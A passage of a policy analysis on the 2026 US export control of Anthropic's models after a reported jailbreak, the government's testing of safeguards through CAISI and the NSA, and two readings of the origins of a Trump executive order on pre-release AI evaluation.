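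A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. The regulation cited in the letter concerns diversion to foreign intelligence services. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it ended that access without needing a threat. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, although the order is voluntary. Worry about foreign access explains the letter's legal basis and its coverage of Mythos better than the jailbreak does, and anger at Anthropic may have affected how quickly the government acted.

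On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department for the technical evaluations behind the decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether the department had held every model to the same standard and what would justify lifting the order. The published record still contains no answers to these questions, so nobody can say with confidence that a tested capability triggered the order.

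Testing played a clearer role in how the export control ended. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Government evaluators tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they judged both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn quickly of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, thus announced that he had approved a commercial model in the same month that Trump's order disclaimed any mandatory preclearance.

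The government treated OpenAI similarly, but less severely. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on 26 June, and it said such a process should not become the long-term default. Neither case involved a published threshold, and in both the government's influence went well beyond what the executive order provides for.

### The evaluation centre and its origins

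The evaluators who tested Fable's safeguards work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after the executive order of October 2023. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety, which put him in charge of its tests for dangerous capabilities. He had helped build the first such tests, and his Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4.

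That August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require the results to be public and did not cover other frontier companies. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety", and directed it towards national security and American competitiveness. A month later Trump's AI Action Plan called on it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Nine months before Mythos, the administration had rejected the institute's name and much of its language but kept the testing. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the renamed institute to stop publishing its assessments days after signing the 2026 order.

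The NSA's role also has a precedent. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told the agency to develop, in coordination with the AI Safety Institute, classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks. Trump ordered a very similar classified benchmarking process twenty months later.

### Two readings of the 2026 order

On one reading, the order is strong evidence against the origin claim. The administration had strong political reasons to avoid the safety community's ideas, and its officials could have used the 10^26 compute threshold already in California law. They chose a capability threshold instead and assigned it to the NSA, an intelligence agency with its own reason to care whether a program can break into computers and the staff to find out. Officials acted because a product's abilities alarmed them directly, so they hardly needed a theory of AI risk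 to see why testing mattered. A compute threshold would also have suited them poorly, because it would have covered every large model when they were worried about one.

The other reading is that the administration gave a security agency control of a process that others had built. Officials knew what Mythos could do because Anthropic had tested the model and published the results. Anthropic had also held back a general release, in line with its safety policy on dangerous capabilities. A government evaluation centre already existed, and the leading developers were used to giving it their models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the new framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The order's stage for "trusted partners" also resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos two months earlier.

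The second reading better explains the form of the order. Officials had about eight weeks between the Mythos announcement and the signing, which was enough time to adapt a system of pre-release testing but very little to invent one. The first reading explains which dangers the order covers. Biden's order had named self-replication and deception, concerns that came largely from AI safety research. Trump's order names neither, and its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, where the NSA had expertise long before anyone tested a language model.
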